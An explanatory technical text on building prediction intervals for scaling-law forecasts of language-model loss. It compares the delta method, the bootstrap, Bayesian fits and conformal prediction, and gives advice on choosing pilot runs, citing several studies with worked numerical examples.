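A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new result with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Coverage is the share of new results that actually fall within their intervals. Forecasters can calculate an interval for a target run in several ways, each of which assumes something about how that run relates to the pilot runs.

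### The delta method

The delta method converts uncertainty about the fitted parameters into uncertainty about the forecast. Let θ stand for the floor, amplitude and exponent, and Cov(θ) for the table of their variances and covariances. J is the list of derivatives of the forecast, which give the effect of a small change in each parameter. Then

variance of the forecast = Jᵀ · Cov(θ) · J

The low-floor curve, L = 1.7 + 10^(−0.1x), again serves as the example, with pilot runs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 6, the derivatives of the predicted loss are 1 with respect to the floor, 0.25 with respect to the amplitude and −3.5 with respect to the exponent. If each pilot loss has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard errors of the three parameters are about 19σ, 19σ and 2.7σ. Treating the parameter errors as independent would give the forecast a standard error of 22σ. Including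 their covariances gives the correct figure of 5.4σ, which is smaller because the errors largely offset each other.

The delta method assumes that the formula is right and that the forecast changes almost linearly with small parameter errors. The linear approximation is reasonable with σ = 0.003 but would be poor with σ = 0.03, because the standard error of the exponent would then be 0.08, nearly as large as the exponent itself.

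The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the scatter around the curve, and four runs with three fitted parameters leave only one degree of freedom for this. A 95 per cent interval then extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the forecast, instead of the 1.96 that would apply if σ were known. If the estimate of σ were 0.003, the interval at x = 6 would be the forecast plus or minus 0.2, while the expected improvement over the largest pilot run is only 0.25.

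In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used the delta method to forecast the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They predicted 79.6 per cent on ImageNet, with a 95 per cent interval from 78.8 to 80.4. Another group had measured 79.2 per cent, within this interval, for a model of the same size and amount of training. One successful forecast is little evidence of how often such intervals contain the measured value. The comparison is also imperfect because the measured model saw each image about nine times, while the forecast assumed little repetition.

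Their interval also covers only the uncertainty about the curve and omits the σ² that a new run's noise adds. Zhao and Ren similarly illustrate an uncertainty band that widens with distance from the pilot runs, but their band assumes that the floor is known and that the power law continues.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap refits the model to random samples of the pilot runs, drawn with replacement, instead of using derivatives. This captures curved relationships that the delta method misses, but it needs more than a handful of runs. With four pilot runs, about a third of the samples contain only one or two distinct runs, too few to determine three parameters. Each refit must also reach its best fit, a condition the original Chinchilla analysis did not meet.

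*Practical Scaling Laws* explains that even a well-executed bootstrap understates the uncertainty of a new run, because the bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve varies but not how far a new run may fall from that curve. Adding pilot runs narrows the interval, but it does not reduce the noise in the new run or correct a formula of the wrong shape.

If a developer trained 100 copies of each of the four pilot runs, the standard error of the fitted forecast at x = 6 would fall to 0.54σ. A 95 per cent interval based only on that error, without the new run's own noise, would then contain the new run's loss about 65 per cent of the time, even if the formula were perfect. With only one copy of each pilot run, leaving out the noise would hardly matter, because σ is small compared with the fit's standard error of 5.4σ.

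Some sets of runs are noisier than usual. One public collection used in *Practical Scaling Laws* has repeated runs for 18 combinations of model size and data. Losses typically differed by 0.027 between repeats, but by 0.17 to 0.36 in three cases.

For benchmark scores, variation around the fitted curve can be the main source of uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructed 95 per cent prediction intervals for scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. The width of the intervals came mainly from variation that would remain even if the statistical model's parameters were known, so a bootstrap of the fit alone would have missed most of the uncertainty.

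Mlodozeniec and Frei avoid depending on one fitted curve by using an algorithm that finds guaranteed bounds on the forecasts of all curves whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. The range between these bounds shows how much the pilot runs leave undecided, but it has no stated probability of containing the target loss. Its width depends on the tolerance, and it covers only forecasts from curves that follow the chosen formula.

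### Bayesian fits

In a Bayesian fit, the forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameters based on what is known before the pilot runs. Each set of parameters then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the pilot losses:

probability after the pilot runs ∝ probability before them × probability of the pilot losses given the parameters

The forecast averages over all parameter values with these updated probabilities. Adding the noise of a new run gives a prediction interval.

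A good prior helps most with parameters that the pilot runs barely determine. Suppose experience with similar models suggests a floor of 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the running example with σ = 0.003, this prior would reduce the standard error at x = 6 from 0.016 to about 0.008. But if the prior were centred on 1.8 and the true floor were 1.7, the forecast would be too high by about 0.022, almost three times the reported standard error. More runs at the pilot scales would correct this mistake only slowly.

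*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a prior over whole scaling curves. Researchers train a prior-data fitted network on artificial curves drawn from this prior, so that it learns to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The paper reports reliable predictions for irregular real curves from a few small-scale observations. If the prior includes curves that bend, the prediction interval can allow for a bend beyond the pilot runs, but the assumed frequency of such bends comes from the prior.

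### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits a curve to some training runs, measures the curve's errors on separate calibration runs, and uses those errors to set the width of the prediction interval.

Suppose there are 19 calibration runs and the target coverage is 90 per cent. The forecaster sorts the 19 errors by absolute size and extends the interval on each side of the forecast by the 18th smallest. If the 19 calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has a probability of 18/20 of being among the 18 smallest of the 20, so the coverage is at least 90 per cent. If the forecasting formula is wrong, the interval is wider but the guarantee still holds.

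A finite 90 per cent interval with this guarantee requires at least 9 calibration runs, and a 95 per cent interval requires at least 19, in addition to the runs used for fitting.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this method to scaling laws, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. They tested it on simulated losses resembling those of the Pythia models. Standard 95 per cent intervals from least squares had only 61 per cent coverage at scales beyond the calibration range, while conformal intervals with a 90 per cent target had 89.7 per cent. Both figures are for "joint" coverage. If that means the losses at all the larger scales had to fall inside their intervals at once, some of the least-squares shortfall could occur even if each interval were valid on its own.

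They also report a proof that the method has valid coverage for any fitted scaling law "without distributional assumptions". This cannot hold for every possible target run. In the earlier example, the bend at x = 4 raises the loss at x = 6 from 1.951 to 2.016 but does not affect the pilot and calibration runs, which only go up to x = 3. The method therefore returns the same interval with or without the bend, and if that interval is too narrow to include both values, it must miss at least one of them. A wider interval could include both, but a larger bend would put the loss outside that interval too.

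The guarantee of split conformal prediction holds only if the errors are exchangeable with the target error, so "without distributional assumptions" can only mean that the errors may have a distribution of any shape. The 89.7 per cent result suggests that exchangeability nearly held in the simulation, but it does not show that it would hold for a real model at a new scale.

Extrapolation can break exchangeability even when the curve does not bend. Suppose a forecaster fits the low-floor curve to the four pilot runs and calibrates the prediction intervals on many new runs at the same four scales. The errors on these runs have a standard deviation of about 1.3σ, compared with 5.5σ at x = 6. A nominal 90 per cent interval would therefore contain the target loss only about 30 per cent of the time.

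*Practical Scaling Laws* reduces this problem by calibrating on extrapolation errors. The procedure sorts the runs by the quantity being extrapolated, such as compute, fits the curve to the lowest 40 per cent and records its errors on the rest. It then raises that share by 5 percentage points at a time, refitting the curve and recording the errors at each step, until the share passes 85 per cent. If the middle 90 per cent of the errors range from forecasts 1 per cent too low to forecasts 3 per cent too high, a new forecast of 2.00 becomes an interval from about 1.94 to 2.02.

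This matches the forecaster's problem better, but it still assumes that the next extrapolation will go about as well as earlier ones. Runs that span a factor of 1,000 in compute include no example of extrapolating 1,000 times beyond the largest of them. The recorded errors are also correlated, because the procedure predicts the same large runs from several cuts, so 100 errors carry less information than 100 independent forecasts would.

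### What weighting can repair

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to some cases where the calibration and target inputs have different distributions. It gives each calibration error an importance weight, which the forecaster has to know or estimate accurately from unlabelled target inputs.

The rule linking inputs to outcomes must also stay the same. *JAWS* (2022) formally states the remaining condition, which is that the target distribution must give no probability to inputs that are impossible in training. A scaling forecast breaks this condition because no pilot run has the target's compute, so the target's weight is infinite.

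The method returns an infinitely wide interval when the target case has too much of the total weight. The calculation gives the target its own weight, which represents an error of unknown size. With 99 calibration cases of equal weight, a 90 per cent interval is finite only if the target's weight is at most 11 times that of each calibration case. Above that, the unknown error accounts for more than 10 per cent of the total weight.

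*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for producing 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets. On five datasets, the hardest test required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete more than 28 days old after training only on younger concrete. On the other two, the test inputs were similar to the training inputs, but their relationship to the output had changed, for example because of a new type of engine fault.

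On ordinary held-out data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of the results on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always return a finite interval was between 40 and 75 per cent. The weighted conformal method failed to give a finite interval for 98 per cent of cases in the extrapolation datasets. Its coverage was only 67 per cent on the few older concrete samples where it gave one. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not make finite intervals more common.

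When only the rule changed, the inputs still overlapped, so the weights stayed finite and the method could return intervals that looked ordinary but had no valid guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends conformal methods to unknown departures from exchangeability. But Lawal and colleagues explain that the possible loss of coverage grows with the distance between the calibration and target distributions, and pilot runs alone cannot measure that distance for an untested scale.

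Good performance within the training range was also a poor guide to choosing a method. Tuning the methods on training data improved their intervals on similar data, but this improvement was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the improvement under the hardest shifts. For Gaussian processes, the choice of smoothness assumption changed coverage under these shifts by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. These were general-purpose predictors, and a scaling law with the right formula might extrapolate much better. The results still show that 95 per cent coverage inside the observed range is weak evidence of coverage outside it.

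### How the pilot runs change the variance

Choosing different pilot runs can narrow a prediction interval more than changing the method used to calculate it. The table shows the variance multiplier for the forecast at x = 6 when runs are added to the original four pilots. The first column of multipliers treats the floor as known, and the second is for the low-floor curve with a fitted floor. The columns use different measures of noise, so multipliers are comparable only within a column. Compute is in multiples of the smallest pilot run, and the target run uses 1,000,000 of these units.

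| Added runs | Extra compute | Multiplier, floor known | Multiplier, floor fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 | 29 |
| Four at x = 0 | 4 | 3.0 | 27 |
| One at each pilot scale | 1,111 | 2.15 | 14.5 |
| One at x = 4 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Nine at each pilot scale | 9,999 | 0.43 | 2.9 |

Adding one run at x = 4 reduces the variance more than repeating every pilot run once, especially if the floor has to be fitted, but takes nine times as much compute. Repeating every pilot run nine times would use the same compute and reduce the variance further. If noise were the only problem, many small runs would be a better use of compute.

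A larger run can reveal a bend above x = 3, but only one that begins below the run's own scale. If the exponent drops fairly sharply from 0.1 to 0.05 at x = 4, as in the earlier example, the loss of a run at x = 4 would be only about 0.003 higher than expected without the bend, which could be noise. At x = 5 the difference would be about 0.039, but that run would use a tenth of the target run's compute.

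Repeating the smallest run, at x = 0, barely reduces the variance when the floor is fitted, but it shows how noisy the runs are. Four repeats increase the degrees of freedom from one to five, so a 95 per cent interval for the curve extends 2.6 standard errors either side instead of 12.7. For the same estimated noise, the interval becomes about five times narrower, and the four repeats together use 0.4 per cent of the compute of the largest pilot run. This assumes that small and large runs are equally noisy and follow the same curve. The smallest runs may not follow it if their training settings are unsuitable.

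### Advice from two studies of pilot runs

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They held out the largest model size in each family and predicted its loss from the smaller ones. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 per cent, and they cite differences of up to 3.5 per cent between random seeds. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18 per cent.

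An error of 4 per cent is much larger than the errors of the best loss forecasts described earlier, and the seed variation in those studies was well under 1 per cent. The guide's figure is therefore a realistic expectation for a varied collection of public models, whose training was not always consistent, but carefully controlled runs can produce smaller errors.

Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and recommend training models of different sizes instead of repeating each size with several seeds. Using different sizes helps reveal the shape of the curve and also averages out some of the noise. Larger pilots usually helped, but not always, because a single unusual run could spoil the fit. Leaving out each model in turn did not reliably identify such a run.

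They also recommend fitting the curve to losses recorded throughout training, excluding the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this exclusion lowered the error from more than 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. Measurements from the same run share its seed and are not independent, so a delta-method interval that treated 50 of them as 50 separate runs would be too narrow.

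If the budget allows, a developer can train the target model for up to 30 per cent of its run and extrapolate the rest. This removes the need to extrapolate across model sizes, though it takes far more compute than the usual pilot runs. At the other extreme, a developer can take the effect of model size from another model family and train a single smaller model. This method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 per cent from measurements of a 1-billion-parameter one. For OPT, the error at 175 billion parameters was 37 per cent when predicting from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 per cent from a 13-billion one and 15 per cent from a 30-billion one.

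*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of choosing pilot runs for language models and for models that combine images and text. It uses results from over 1,000 trained models of each type to build a surrogate, a program that quickly estimates the loss of a new run. It then uses the surrogate to simulate many forecasting projects, each predicting results at 20 times the largest pilot budget, and repeats each project with ten seeds.

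No combination of pilot runs and fitting method was best for both types of model. The Chinchilla formula generally predicted loss better than a simple power law. A power law predicted the best model size well when the pilot runs were arranged in a systematic grid. CARBS, a search method that concentrates on promising settings, found good small models early, but its runs covered too narrow a range to forecast the best model size well. Concentrating pilot runs on the settings that look best at small scale can therefore leave too little information about how the best settings change with scale.

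These comparisons extend only to 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than are used to train current large models. The surrogate also had a typical error of 0.27 on held-out language-model results, so the benchmark is better evidence about general differences between strategies than about small differences in forecast error.

A developer can test extrapolation directly before making the real forecast by holding out the largest pilot run. In the running example, a curve fitted at x = 0, 1 and 2 should predict the loss at x = 3 with an error whose standard deviation is about 0.011. An error of 0.01 would therefore be unremarkable, but an error of 0.03 would suggest that the formula or the training settings are wrong. After the test, the developer should put the largest run back into the fit, because it has the greatest influence on the forecast. Even a successful test covers only a tenfold increase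 in compute, whereas the real forecast covers a further thousandfold increase.
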